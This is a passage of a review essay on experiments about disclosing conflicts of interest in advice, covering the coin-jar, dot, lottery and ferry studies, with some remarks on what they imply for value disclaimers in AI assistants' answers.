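### Conflicts an advisor can refuse

Advisors can sometimes avoid a conflict of interest, as when a doctor declines a drug company's consulting fee. Sah and Loewenstein repeated the dot experiment with 101 new pairs, but let each advisor choose between earning $5 if the recipient guessed accurately and $10 if the recipient guessed at least 100 dots too high. Sixty-three percent of advisors chose the conflicted option when their choice would stay secret, compared with 33 percent when they would have to disclose it.

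Advice was on average 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it. With disclosure, the share of recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 percent, and their average earnings rose from 71 cents to $1.73. Advisors who refused the conflict earned less on average than those who accepted it ($1.79 versus $3.33). About three quarters of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

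In a third experiment, 248 alumni of an American university acted as advisors who could accept or refuse a conflict of interest, and some could also choose whether to disclose their decision. Advisors accepted the conflict 39 percent of the time without disclosure, 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory and 24 percent when it was optional. When disclosure was optional, every advisor who refused the conflict told the recipient. Surprisingly, 11 of the 20 who accepted it also disclosed their decision. Most of these 11 cited ethical reasons, such as the recipient's right to know, but two hoped that disclosure would persuade the recipient to help them earn more.

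Disclosure improved the advice by reducing the number of advisors with conflicts of interest. It had no clear effect on the advice of those who still chose to have a conflict. In the third experiment, their advice was 144 dots too high without disclosure and 146 with compulsory disclosure. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who chose the conflict themselves may not feel that disclosing it licenses them to give biased advice, since they cannot blame the situation.

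That explanation covers moral licensing, but these advisors still had a strategic reason to exaggerate, because they could expect recipients who knew about the conflict to discount their advice. The results are therefore some evidence against strategic exaggeration as the main cause of the original effect. The evidence is weak because only 17 advisors in one experiment and 14 in the other accepted a conflict they had to disclose, and people willing to do that may differ from those who accept one in secret.

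Many conflicts of interest are hard to refuse. A surgeon who is paid for each operation, for example, would have to change jobs to avoid hers. Applying the result to AI is an inference from experiments on people, and it may hold only in part. A developer could give up a commercial stake instead of disclosing it, but it cannot avoid making value choices that shape its assistant's answers.

### Penalties

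For *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (2009), Church and Kuang had 202 students play investors and advisors to test two features of financial advice that they thought the coin-jar experiment left out. Clients can keep their money if they distrust the advisor, and they can sometimes have the advisor punished.

Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could invest any of them in a risky asset. She also had to predict a hidden number between 1 and 100. If her prediction was within 10 of it, the points she had invested doubled, and otherwise they halved. Her advisor knew the number lay between 26 and 50, so his honest best guess was 38. He earned 100 points plus 40 percent of the number she predicted, but he lost this bonus if she invested nothing.

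In some groups the investor could also choose, before she knew the outcome, to penalise bad advice. If she chose to do so and lost money, she paid 10 points, and the advisor lost 25 points if his number was more than 10 away from the true number, 32.

| Condition | Advisor's distance from 38 | Investor's error | Investor's earnings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no penalty | 20 | 22 | 93 |
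| Penalty only | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure only | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure and penalty | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Unlike in the coin-jar experiment, disclosure alone did not make the advice worse, but it did not significantly improve it either (p = 0.22). Church and Kuang attribute the difference to the investor's freedom to keep her money. When there was no penalty, 22 percent of investors invested nothing after a disclosure and none did without a disclosure, so an advisor who expected this had a reason to look honest.

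Disclosure combined with the penalty produced significantly less biased advice than the other three conditions taken together (p = 0.04), and more accurate predictions. The threat of the penalty seems to have deterred advisors more than the expected loss alone would have. An advisor who said 100 instead of 38 to an investor who believed him gained about 25 points, and the penalty would have taken away the same amount. But only 15 percent of investors with disclosure used the penalty, so his expected loss was about 4 points. A purely selfish advisor who knew this would have exaggerated. Church and Kuang think advisors expected more investors to punish them once the conflict was disclosed.

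Each condition had only 21 to 31 pairs, so these averages are imprecise. The penalty was also certain once an investor had chosen it and lost money on bad advice, whereas a real client usually has to prove that her advisor, not the market, caused the loss.

### Reputation

An advisor who gives bad advice may lose future clients. Cain and Banker describe experiments by Koch and Schmidt which suggest that disclosure reduces bias when recipients get feedback and advisors can build a reputation. The advisors in those experiments knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and recipients often learned from the feedback that the advice had fallen outside that range.

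Deck and Tracy got the opposite result with 72 participants. In each round, two advisors looked at pictures of two jars of coins and estimated the value of each. Each recipient chose an advisor, usually after seeing both advisors' average star ratings from earlier recipients, and then used that advisor's estimates to pick a jar. She earned the value of her jar if the researchers drew that round for payment. After picking, she learned its value, received a rough indication of the other jar's value, and rated her advisor.

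An advisor earned 75 cents whenever a recipient chose him and another 50 cents if she then picked jar A. He therefore had a reason to favour jar A but a stronger reason to keep his rating high. A one-star lead in the ratings made an advisor about 32 percentage points more likely to be chosen.

The researchers compared advisors' estimates of the same jar when it served as A and when it served as B. Without disclosure, advisors valued a jar 11 cents lower as A than as B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Concern for their reputation seems to have been enough to keep them honest. When recipients knew about the 50 cents, advisors valued the same jar 52 cents higher as A than as B.

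That is a small bias on jars worth about $17.80, compared with the $4.00 that disclosure added in the original coin-jar experiment. It is also uncertain. There were only 36 advisors, and although a simple test gave p = 0.01, an analysis that allowed for each advisor making many estimates gave p = 0.099. If the effect is real, it did not hurt the advisors' ratings, which were about the same in both conditions.

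### Professional norms

The advisors in most of these experiments were students or other volunteers, who had no professional duty to their recipients. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, argues that disclosure reminds advisors of what people in their position are supposed to do, which reduces bias if they believe the norm is to put clients first and increases it if they believe everyone in their position looks after themselves.

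A series of studies with real money at stake tested how disclosure affects bias in advice. When ordinary participants played the advisor, disclosure tended to increase bias in financial advice, where they thought self-interest was normal, and to decrease it in medical advice, where they expected the patient to come first. Among practising financial and medical professionals, disclosure typically decreased bias in both fields.

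In terms of the model Deck and Tracy used, disclosure draws attention to *n*, and its effect depends on what *n* already is. This could explain how the coin-jar students reacted. Nobody had told them that they owed a duty of care when estimating coins, and a disclosed incentive to push a number up may have made the task look like a game of bluff. If Sah is right, experiments with students overstate how badly a good doctor will behave after disclosing, though they may be a better guide to salespeople who call themselves advisors.

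### Advice that the advisor can defend

Cain and Banker object that lying was unrealistically obvious, first of all in Koch and Schmidt's experiments. Feedback there could show a recipient that her advisor had given a number he knew to be false, and disclosing his incentive to lie was then especially damaging. Most patients never get such clear evidence. During the opioid crisis, many doctors who had taken money from drug manufacturers could plausibly say they had prescribed the drugs to relieve pain, and many of them probably believed it.

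They make a similar objection to the penalties in Church and Kuang's experiment. If an investor had chosen to punish an advisor and lost money, the advisor was penalized automatically when his number was outside the permitted range. Church and Kuang had already conceded that the threat would be weaker where bad advice might be an honest mistake.

Cain and Banker object to Sah's comparison between medicine and finance. In some of her designs, the medical advisors knew that one option was clearly better for the patient, so they had no excuse for recommending the other, while the financial advisors did have an excuse. The difference in their behaviour could therefore come from the excuse and not from medical norms. According to Cain and Banker, when Sah removed the excuse in both settings, the results showed only that a reminder of medical norms reduces deliberate lying.

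Deck and Tracy's experiment, published a year later, supports them. It used jars of coins so that advisors could always claim to believe their estimates, and disclosure did not reduce bias even though reputations were at stake. Koch and Schmidt's experiment differed in other ways too, so comparing the two is not a clean test.

The dot experiments help show which part of the objection matters. Every advisor in them knew the exact number, so anyone who gave a much higher one was lying. Disclosure still made the advice worse when advisors could not refuse the conflict, so the advisor's knowledge did not protect the recipient. In Koch and Schmidt's experiments, the recipient could often find out what the advisor knew.

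The objection has less force against the experiments on refusing a conflict. Recipients in those experiments did not learn the true number before they guessed, so they could not tell if an advisor was lying. Disclosure helped them because advisors did not want to admit to a conflict. This works only if advisors see the payment as something to be ashamed of. A doctor who is sure that her consulting fee does not influence her may disclose it comfortably.

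If real bias is mostly unintentional, as Cain and Banker hold, the original experiments are open to the same criticism, because their advisors suggested higher values than they believed. In the coin-jar experiment, advisors suggested $24.16 for jars they privately valued at $16.95, and in the house-price experiment they suggested about $52,000 more than they thought the houses were worth. Cain and Banker accept that some of this bias was deliberate, but reply that recipients still could not tell whether an advisor believed his own advice.

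The private estimates are the closest these two experiments come to measuring sincere bias. They were slightly higher for coin-jar advisors with a conflict than for those without one, but the difference was not significant. Cain took it as a hint that some advisors had come to believe their own exaggerations. Disclosure raised the private estimates by 16 cents for the coin jar and by about $700 for a $200,000 house, and chance could easily have produced either change. However, advisors earned extra for accurate private estimates, which gave them a reason to be honest with themselves that a doctor with a consulting fee does not have.

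## Experiments on how much recipients discount

Biased advice harms recipients only to the extent that they fail to correct for it. In the coin-jar and house-price experiments, recipients who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by less than their advisors had inflated it. Researchers have seen the same mistake in other tasks. They have also seen some recipients reject good advice and others trust an advisor more because he had disclosed a conflict.

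### Numbers that stick

A recipient who wants to correct for an advisor's commission has to guess how tempting he finds the money and how seriously he takes his professional duties. She may also decide that he, unlike other advisors, isn't influenced by it. Cain cites research in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor.

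Even a suspicious recipient may stay too close to the advisor's number because of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just considered. In one demonstration, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and decided whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after it. They then guessed the actual year, which was 451. People with higher digits tended to guess later years, even though the digits were irrelevant.

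Anchoring also occurs when people know that the number comes from an interested party. In a mock trial run by Hastie, Schkade and Payne, the plaintiff asked for damages in one of two ranges, $15 million to $50 million or $50 million to $150 million. The judge said the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. The median award was $15 million after the lower request and $50 million after the higher one.

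Cain and his colleague Moore tested whether a warning would weaken the effect, in an unpublished study of 112 students. The questions covered topics such as the population of the United States, which was 281 million. Each student first considered a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high (422 million) or 50 percent too low (141 million), and then gave their own. Accurate answers improved a student's chance of winning one of three $100 prizes. Before answering, each student read one of four warnings about the suggestions:

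- they came from someone who wanted the student to answer too high;
- they came from someone who wanted the student to answer too low;
- they were random;
- they came from someone who might have wanted to push the student's answer in one direction or the other.

The last is a boilerplate disclosure, which Cain and Moore modelled on the vague notices that financial firms print on their documents.

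Answers averaged about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean after a high suggestion and about 0.35 below it after a low one. Warning students which way someone was pushing them made no significant difference compared with giving them the boilerplate warning. Students who knew the direction of the bias still didn't know its size, so they had to guess how much to adjust.

The study had only about 28 students for each warning, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Its results suggest that a specific warning has little advantage over a vague one, but they don't show that warnings are useless, because every student received one.

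### A second opinion

Comparing two pieces of advice seems to help more than a warning does. In the last of four studies published in 2011, Cain and colleagues compared people who had one conflicted advisor with people who had two advisors, only one of whom had a conflict. People with one advisor took his advice almost at face value, whether or not he disclosed his conflict, while those with two gave the conflicted advisor less weight.

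However, Loewenstein and colleagues explain that disclosure seemed to work only when four conditions came together:

- recipients knew that the unbiased advice was unbiased;
- recipients knew that the biased advice came from someone with a conflict;
- the biased advice was clearly biased;
- both pieces of advice arrived at the same time.

The house-price experiment suggests why a comparison might help. Advisors who disclosed a conflict suggested $255,000 on average, while advisors without a conflict suggested $204,000. A recipient who saw only the first figure would know that it was probably too high, but if she saw both, she could estimate the exaggeration at about $51,000. She would need to know which advisor to believe, though, and she might attribute a gap of only $3,000 to ordinary disagreement.

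Patients and clients rarely get advice in this form. A patient who seeks a second opinion usually hears it days after the first, from a doctor who may be paid in the same way.

### Disclosure as a sign of expertise

Recipients can also correct in the wrong direction. Cain gives the example of a patient whose doctor tells him that a drug's manufacturer funds her research. The patient may conclude that she knows the drug unusually well and trust her recommendation more.

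Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, ran one field study and five experiments on readers of online blogs. They placed a short, clear and conspicuous disclosure in a blog post, where other content competed for readers' attention. Readers who saw the disclosure trusted the blogger more than readers of a post without one, and had a better opinion of the recommendation and the company that sponsored it. These readers seem to have taken the sponsorship as evidence that the blogger was an expert. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think about the disclosure.

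In most laboratory experiments, participants read little besides the advice and the disclosure, so they are likely to think about both. An AI's answer to a question about charity might run to several paragraphs, with a value disclaimer somewhere among them. If users read such answers the way people read blogs, a disclaimer might make the assistant seem thoughtful and lead them to trust its 8 percent figure more. This is an inference from how people read other people's posts, and a sentence about values differs from a notice of sponsorship.

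### A penalty for good advice

The advice in most of these experiments was bad, so distrusting it was sensible. Sah and Feiler (2020) tested good advice in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*. In six experiments with 1,766 people, they found that recipients often penalise an honest advisor for disclosing a conflict of interest.

Five of the experiments used a choice between two lotteries, which the researchers called investment portfolios. Portfolio A was worth $17 on average and Portfolio B $13. In the first experiment, every advisor recommended A and would earn $10 if the recipient took it, so their interests matched. Even so, 33 percent of recipients wanted a different advisor for a future decision when the advisor disclosed the bonus, compared with 14 percent when the advisor did not.

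Some recipients could see every possible prize and judge the advice for themselves. Of these, 13 percent chose the worse portfolio after a disclosure, compared with 4 percent without one. Those who chose it gave up $4 in expected winnings, perhaps to punish the advisor.

The penalty depended on what the advisor recommended and on how he came to have the bonus:

| Advisor's recommendation | Wanted a new advisor, no disclosure | Wanted a new advisor, disclosure |
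|---|---|---|
| Better portfolio, which paid him | 14% | 33% |
| Better portfolio, which paid him; he disclosed as if by choice | 27% | 50% |
| Worse portfolio, which paid him | 32% | 56% |
| Better portfolio, though the worse one paid him | 19% | 20% |
| Better portfolio, though the worse one paid him (repeat) | 14% | 18% |
| As in the repeat, but recipients learned that he had no say in the bonus | 14% | 7% |

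Sah and Feiler argue that recipients blame a conflict of interest on the advisor's character. But an advisor who recommends the better portfolio at his own expense also shows that he puts the recipient first, and in the table the two effects roughly cancel out. Recipients who learned that the researchers had assigned the bonus rated the advisor as significantly more trustworthy than recipients who heard nothing about the bonus. The fall from 14 to 7 percent could be due to chance.

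The sixth experiment produced a similar gain with a doctor who advised against a CT scan for a teenager after a minor car accident. Participants were more willing to listen to him in the future if he added that he was paid for each scan, as doctors are in most hospitals (5.54 versus 4.97 on a seven-point scale).

Some of this penalty is reasonable. A recipient whose advisor earns a bonus from the better portfolio has reason to worry that a future bonus will come from the worse one, so she may be wise to look for another advisor. Choosing the worse portfolio when she can see that it is worse is harder to defend.

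### When the law requires the disclosure

Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suspected that people discount too little partly because they see disclosure as a sign of honesty. Their participants read an email from an insurance agent about two identical car insurance policies from different companies. The agent recommended one, supposedly because that company had better customer service. In some versions, the agent disclosed a higher commission on the recommended policy, and in some of those the agent added that the law required the disclosure.

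Participants discounted the advice when the agent disclosed the commission, and discounted it more when the agent mentioned the law. This was at least partly because they found the agent less trustworthy.

Sah and Feiler, however, found that it made little difference whether the advisor seemed to disclose by choice. In the table above, the share of recipients who wanted a new advisor rose by 19 percentage points when he wrote "I am required to tell you" and by 23 points when he wrote "I would like you to know". This comparison is rough because the samples differed, but a supplementary experiment that compared the two kinds of wording directly also found similar levels of trust. An explicit reference to the law may be harder to overlook than the word "required".

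Taha and Petrocelli describe the extra discounting as making disclosure more effective. The two policies were identical, though, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the agent. The same wording could do harm if the agent recommended a policy that was better.

### Money, careers and politics

The experiments so far concern money. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, compared financial stakes with professional and ideological ones. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,500 American adults and two groups of academic economists, one drawn from the profession's leading research networks. Respondents read the main finding of a paper and rated how much they believed it. They then learned of a conflict of interest and reported how this changed their trust. They were always told that the paper came from a reputable peer-reviewed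 journal.

On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28 percent. The size of the fall depended on what was at stake:

| Author's stake | Fall in trust |
|---|---|
| Money: consulting fees, grants or payment as an expert witness | 27% |
| Career: a possible seat on a company's board | 36% |
| Data: a private company supplied it | 20% |
| Data: the supplier could review the paper before release | 52% |
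| Academic reputation: an earlier book taking the same position | 12% |
| Politics: party membership and large donations | 17% |

The 17 percent figure for politics understates how seriously respondents took ideological stakes, because it includes cases in which the finding went against the author's politics. In that example, the author was a Democrat or a Republican, and the paper found either that access to abortion raised women's lifetime earnings or that it had no effect. Trust fell by 32 percent when a Republican author found no effect and by 19 percent when a Democratic author found a positive effect. The average of these two drops is close to the figure for money.

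Readers' own positions also affected their trust. Among the leading economists, the most conservative distrusted Democratic authors regardless of the findings. Financial conflicts showed a similar pattern. When a trading-strategy paper's author had received $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15 percent among financial economists and by 36 percent among economists who study industries and competition. When a supermarket-merger paper's author had been a paid expert witness for a company, trust fell more among the financial economists. Both groups seem to have made allowances for conflicts like their own.

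Respondents' trust depended more on whether a payment existed than on how large it was. A consulting fee of $10,000 cut trust by 37 percent and one of $1 million cut it by 44 percent.

Barrios and colleagues also estimated how much less a conflicted paper is worth to readers than the same paper without a conflict. This is more than the 28 percent fall in trust, because readers who know that some papers have conflicts are already slightly sceptical before they read the disclosure. If *r* is the fall in trust and *λ* is the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, then:

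discount = *r* / (1 − *λ*(1 − *r*))

The researchers set *λ* at 0.39, the share of papers with a potential conflict in a leading economics journal. With *r* = 0.28, the discount also comes to 39 percent. Readers who give a paper without a conflict a trust score of 100 would then give a conflicted one 61, and would give about 85 to a paper that might be either. Learning of a conflict lowers their score from 85 to 61, or 28 percent. The estimate assumes that readers know how common conflicts are. If they expected none, the discount would be 28 percent.

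Several features of the survey may have exaggerated the effect. Respondents knew it was about conflicts of interest, and the researchers asked them directly how each conflict changed their trust. The researchers also had to turn words into percentages, counting "somewhat" less trust as a fall of 20 percent and "seriously" less as 50 percent, so the ranking of the stakes is more reliable than the exact percentages. And when they counted citations in two economics journals, they found that papers with conflicts were cited no less than others.

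People who are not asked about a conflict of interest may hardly react to it. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports three small experiments in which participants read a scientific claim and then learned that a source disputed it. Whether the source had a vested interest affected beliefs in the student sample, but participants in the other two samples largely ignored it.

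### Whether 39 percent is too much

Barrios and colleagues argue that the loss of trust is roughly what the evidence on bias justifies. Their example is research on quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to stimulate the economy. Every paper with a central bank author found that the policy significantly raised output, compared with half of the other papers.

Their own review of 53 articles on medical research found more mixed results. The odds of a significant result that favoured the manufacturer were 1.39 times as high in industry-funded studies as in others. The ratio was 1.26 for randomised trials and 22.4 for observational studies.

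A rough calculation turns these ratios into discounts. Suppose scientists test 100 ideas, half of them true, and independent studies detect 80 percent of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5 percent of the false ones. Independent studies would then report 42.5 positive results on average, of which 40, or 94 percent, would be correct. If the odds of a positive result were 1.39 times as high in industry-funded studies, they would report about 51. Most of the extra results would be wrong, so about 82 percent of the 51 would be correct. A positive result from an industry-funded study would therefore be about 13 percent less likely to be correct than one from an independent study. The same calculation gives a discount of about 10 percent for randomised trials and 45 percent for observational studies.

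A reader who discounts everything by 39 percent would therefore be far too harsh on trials and slightly too lenient on observational studies. The calculation depends on its assumptions, and it applies medical evidence to a survey that was mostly about economics. But it suggests that people can discount some studies too much and others too little if they react to the presence of a conflict and ignore how much room the study's method leaves for bias.

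### Discounting without a correct answer

Researchers could call a discount too small or too large because their experiments had a correct answer, such as the value of the coins or the better portfolio. When a user asks an assistant how much to give to charity, the only standard is how she weighs the competing considerations, so the right discount differs from one user to the next.

A researcher could ask users for their weights beforehand, but many people have never thought about how much a stranger's good counts compared with their family's. The anchoring experiments offer another method, because the mock jurors had no correct award to find either, yet the gap between $15 million and $50 million showed how strongly the request had influenced them.

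An assistant could similarly recommend giving 8 percent to some users and 3 percent to others, chosen at random, with the same reasons and the same value disclaimer. If the first group then gave 6 percent on average and the second 4 percent, the difference in recommendations would have caused the 2-point gap, since random assignment makes the groups' values the same on average. A disclaimer that helped users follow their own values would shrink that gap. The reasons would have to be identical because a user who is persuaded by a good argument has not failed to discount. The studies of anchoring in people suggest that much of the gap would remain, but that is only a prediction about AI advice.

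In the survey, economists trusted the same paper more or less according to their own politics. They cannot all be right when the question is factual, such as whether access to abortion raises women's earnings, because the answer is the same for every reader. But how much to give depends on the giver, so it matters whether the users who moved away from the assistant's answer were the ones who disagreed with its values. An average fall in trust would not show this.

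A developer also could not simply copy the study with two advisors, because it relied on one of them being unbiased. The nearest equivalent would be two answers side by side, each of which weighs values differently. None of these experiments tested whether people choose better when neither piece of advice is neutral.

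## Experiments on pressure to follow advice after disclosure

Recipients who have decided to discount an advisor's recommendation still have to turn it down, often face to face. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported six experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest made this harder, even though it lowered recipients' trust in the advice. They called this combination the burden of disclosure.

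### Two lotteries

For the first experiment, Sah and colleagues recruited 240 adults at a research truck in Pittsburgh and formed 120 pairs of strangers, each with an advisor and a recipient. The recipient would choose one of two lotteries and roll a die for one of its six prizes. The better lottery had a $20 Amazon voucher, two $5 gift cards, some chocolate and a can of cola. The worse one had three $5 gift cards and similar snacks. Not counting the snacks, a roll was worth $5 on average in the better lottery and $2.50 in the worse one. In a pilot test, 98 percent of people preferred the better lottery.

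The advisor wrote his recommendation and his reasons on a form that listed all the prizes, so the recipient could see as well as he could which lottery was better. He then met her, handed her the form and watched her circle her choice.

In 27 pairs, the advisor won a die roll whichever lottery the recipient chose. In the other 93, he won a roll only if she chose the worse lottery, and he could then roll for the better prizes. The researchers required 41 of these 93 advisors to copy out a statement telling the recipient about their incentive, and told the other 52 not to mention it.

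When the advisor had no conflict, 93 percent of recipients chose the better lottery, but the other pairs behaved very differently. The ratings below are averages on a five-point scale from recipients whose advisor recommended the worse lottery.

| | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Advisors who recommended the worse lottery | 77% | 88% |
| Recipients who chose it after that recommendation | 53% | 81% |
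| Trust that the advisor put her interests first | 3.35 | 2.86 |
| Wish to help the advisor | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| Discomfort at turning him down | 2.57 | 3.14 |
| Pleasure with her choice | 3.82 | 3.49 |

The difference in the advisors' recommendations could be due to chance (p = 0.18), so the extra compliance came mainly from the recipients. The result also holds when the advisors who gave good advice are included. Across all 93 pairs, the share of recipients who chose the worse lottery rose from 42 to 76 percent with disclosure.

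After disclosure, recipients still rated the better lottery as more attractive on average, although most had just chosen the other one. Some advisors seem to have felt freer to act in their own interest after disclosing, a sign of moral licensing. When the recipient had picked the worse lottery, 62 percent of advisors who had disclosed rolled for the better prizes themselves, compared with 33 percent of those who had not.

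### A warning that sounds like a request

When an advisor tells a client that he earns more if she buys a particular fund, the disclosure is meant to warn her, but she may hear it as a request to buy. Sah and colleagues call the resulting pressure the panhandler effect, after the American word for a beggar. Some people cross the street to avoid a beggar because they know that if he asked, they would give to escape the discomfort of refusing.

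Recipients were less pleased with their choice after a disclosure, which is not what one would expect if they had chosen the worse lottery out of generosity toward the advisor. Generosity could otherwise explain the choice. The worse lottery cost the recipient about $2.50 on average and gave the advisor a roll worth about $5, so a recipient who cared as much about the advisor as about herself would have chosen it.

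Recipients' answers about pressure are weaker evidence. Those who reported more pressure were more likely to follow the advice, and reported pressure statistically accounted for a good part of the effect of disclosure. But recipients answered after choosing, and someone who has just given up a better prize may explain the choice to herself as a wish to help.

The follow-up experiments are a better test because several of them kept the advisor's gain the same and changed only the circumstances of the choice. The table shows how many recipients chose the worse lottery after their advisor recommended it.

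| Experiment | No disclosure | Advisor disclosed in person and watched her choose | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger prizes (53 pairs) | 36% | 82% | |
| Disclosure by a third party (60 pairs) | | 84% | 52% when a note from the researchers disclosed the conflict |
| Shared knowledge (96 pairs) | | 92% | 72% with a note the advisor knew about; 47% with a note he did not know about |
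| Privacy and second thoughts (97 pairs) | 28% when he watched; 15% in private | 88% | 59% when she chose in private; 50% after a private chance to change her mind |
| Advisor knows more than the recipient (58 pairs) | 64% | 87% | |

In the third-party experiment, some recipients learned of the conflict from a note on the back of their instructions, which asked them not to mention it to the advisor. They trusted the advice no more than recipients whose advisor had told them himself, but they were less keen to help him (3.07 versus 3.77 out of five) and less uncomfortable about turning him down (2.48 versus 3.32). Learning of the conflict lowered trust regardless of the source, but the pressure to follow the advice depended on hearing about the conflict from the advisor.

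The note left recipients unsure whether the advisor knew that they had learned of his conflict. In the next experiment, the researchers told some recipients that he knew about the note and others that he didn't. Compliance was lowest when the advisor didn't know. A recipient can then refuse without seeming unhelpful, because as far as he can tell, she just prefers the other prizes. Even when both sides knew about the note, fewer recipients complied (72 percent) than when the advisor disclosed the conflict himself (92 percent), though the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

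In the experiment on privacy, the researchers replaced the advisor's die roll with a $5 voucher, emailed later so that he could leave early. Some recipients chose after he had gone, while others chose in front of him and could revise their choice once he had left. After a disclosure, 43 percent of the recipients who had complied in his presence switched to the better lottery. None of those who had complied without a disclosure switched, which suggests that they had believed the advice and that those who switched had only gone along with it.

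Privacy did not remove the whole effect, since disclosure still raised compliance from 15 to 59 percent among recipients who chose alone. The advisor would find out days later, when his voucher did or didn't arrive, and some recipients may have felt sorry to disappoint him even then. Some may also have complied out of generosity. The second chance worked better, leaving a gap of only 22 points between recipients with and without a disclosure (50 versus 28 percent), which was not significant. With only 49 pairs, though, the comparison could easily have missed a real gap of that size.

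The remaining two experiments tested whether the effect depended on prizes being small or on recipients being able to judge the lotteries themselves. With a top prize of $50, complying cost a recipient about $5 on average, and disclosure increased compliance even more. The researchers also hid one prize in each lottery from the recipient, so the advisor knew more and might have had a good reason to recommend the lottery that paid him. Disclosure still raised compliance.

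Sah and colleagues recommend that someone other than the advisor disclose the conflict, that recipients make important decisions away from the advisor, and that they have an impersonal way to decline. These measures clearly reduce the pressure that a personal disclosure adds. It is less clear whether disclosure with these measures is better than no disclosure, because the two experiments with notes had no group without a disclosure. The nearest comparison is the first experiment, where 53 percent complied without a disclosure, and the rates with notes were little or no lower.

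Outside the laboratory, disclosures sent by post may also have little effect on how much recipients trust their advisers. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues found that patients who were mailed disclosures knew more about their doctors' financial ties to industry, but trusted their doctor and hospital about as much as other patients did.

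### Fear of giving offence

Loewenstein, Sah and Cain (2012) used the example of a patient who refuses to join a clinical trial to explain insinuation anxiety to doctors. This is the worry that rejecting advice will imply that a conflict of interest has swayed the adviser. A patient might refuse because she dislikes risk or is content with her present drug. But if her doctor has just told her that he earns a fee for each patient he enrols, he may suspect that she thinks the fee has swayed him. She may then agree to the trial to avoid implying this.

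The panhandler effect is a reluctance to seem unhelpful, and insinuation anxiety is a reluctance to seem distrustful. A used-car salesman who tells a customer that he needs one more sale to keep his job may produce the first but probably not the second, because he already knows that customers distrust him. If the seller is an old friend who calls the car a bargain, turning it down could suggest that the customer thinks he would exploit their friendship to make a sale.

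The three researchers tested insinuation anxiety in four experiments published in 2018. In the first three, participants imagined being a patient and listened to a recording of a doctor recommending one of two options. They then rated, from one to five, how much they trusted him, how likely they were to follow his advice, and how much they worried that rejecting it would make him think they saw him as biased.

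The first experiment, with 112 participants, used the clinical trial. Disclosing a referral fee lowered trust from 4.02 to 3.68 and raised the worry about implying bias from 2.41 to 3.13, but did not significantly change participants' willingness to follow the advice.

The second experiment had 785 participants and varied who disclosed the doctor's financial interest. In the third, with 485 university alumni, the doctor had a career interest in the trial. He was on the team running it and needed to enroll more patients before he could publish in a top journal. In one version he added that plenty of other patients were eligible, and in another he said that joining would help him tremendously.

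| Disclosure | Trust | Worry about implying bias | Likelihood of following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial interest** | | | |
| None | 3.91 | 2.28 | 3.73 |
| Doctor disclosed it | 3.41 | 2.73 | 3.14 |
| Doctor disclosed it, as the law required | 3.47 | 2.78 | 3.25 |
| Receptionist handed over a sheet | 3.32 | 2.54 | 2.89 |
| **Career interest** | | | |
| None | 3.63 | 1.98 | 3.01 |
| Doctor said he had nothing to gain | 3.86 | 1.71 | 3.07 |
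| Small interest | 3.24 | 2.32 | 2.69 |
| Larger interest | 3.17 | 2.37 | 2.51 |

The worry rose whenever the doctor disclosed an interest, whether money or a publication, and the size of the career interest made no significant difference. It rose less when the information came from the receptionist. The wish to help the doctor fell after the financial disclosures and stayed the same after the career ones, so the panhandler effect cannot explain the worry. Patients may think it improper for a doctor to ask them for favours.

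Mentioning a legal requirement made no difference, unlike in Taha and Petrocelli's insurance experiment. The doctor's patients may have seen less reason to think him unusually honest in the first place.

These ratings show that people recognise insinuation anxiety, but the ratings are weak evidence that it controls their decisions. The average answer was below the middle of the scale except after the referral fee, so participants otherwise tended to disagree that they were worried. The question may also exaggerate how much disclosure increases the anxiety. People who haven't heard about a fee have little reason to think the doctor will believe they suspect him of bias, so mentioning the fee would raise the rating even if it made nobody hesitate. In the two larger experiments, participants who received a disclosure were less likely to follow the advice, as rule-makers would hope.

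The researchers argue that people who only imagine refusing a doctor underestimate how awkward it would be. They therefore ran the fourth experiment on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island, where a member of their team, dressed as a professional, paid 253 passengers $5 each to fill in a short survey. Each passenger could keep the cash or swap it for a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. The interviewer earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery.

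Eight percent of passengers chose the lottery when the interviewer gave no advice, 20 percent when he recommended it, and 42 percent when he disclosed his bonus before recommending it. The researchers also had him make an unrelated disclosure to some passengers, that the lottery carried some risk, to check whether a longer conversation alone persuaded people. Of these passengers, 17 percent chose the lottery.

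Passengers who heard about the bonus trusted the interviewer less than the other passengers he advised. They also reported more insinuation anxiety, though not quite significantly (p = 0.07). Both changes, and the increase in compliance, appeared only among women. After the disclosure, 47 percent of women took the lottery, compared with 15 percent of those who heard only the recommendation. Among men the figures were 29 and 32 percent. The researchers had not predicted this difference. They suggest several explanations, including that women may have expected more loyalty from the interviewer or felt that he had more authority. Because the experiment used only one interviewer, a man, it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Women who heard the disclosure also felt more pressure to help him, so they may have been responding to both that pressure and insinuation anxiety.

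The ferry passengers gave up an average of 28 cents by taking the lottery. Some may have been willing to lose that much to avoid an awkward moment or to give a stranger 50 cents. Sah and colleagues point out that in other economic games people usually behave much the same when the stakes rise tenfold. Still, the largest loss in any of these disclosure experiments was a few dollars, so they don't show whether a client would put $40,000 in the wrong fund to avoid embarrassment.

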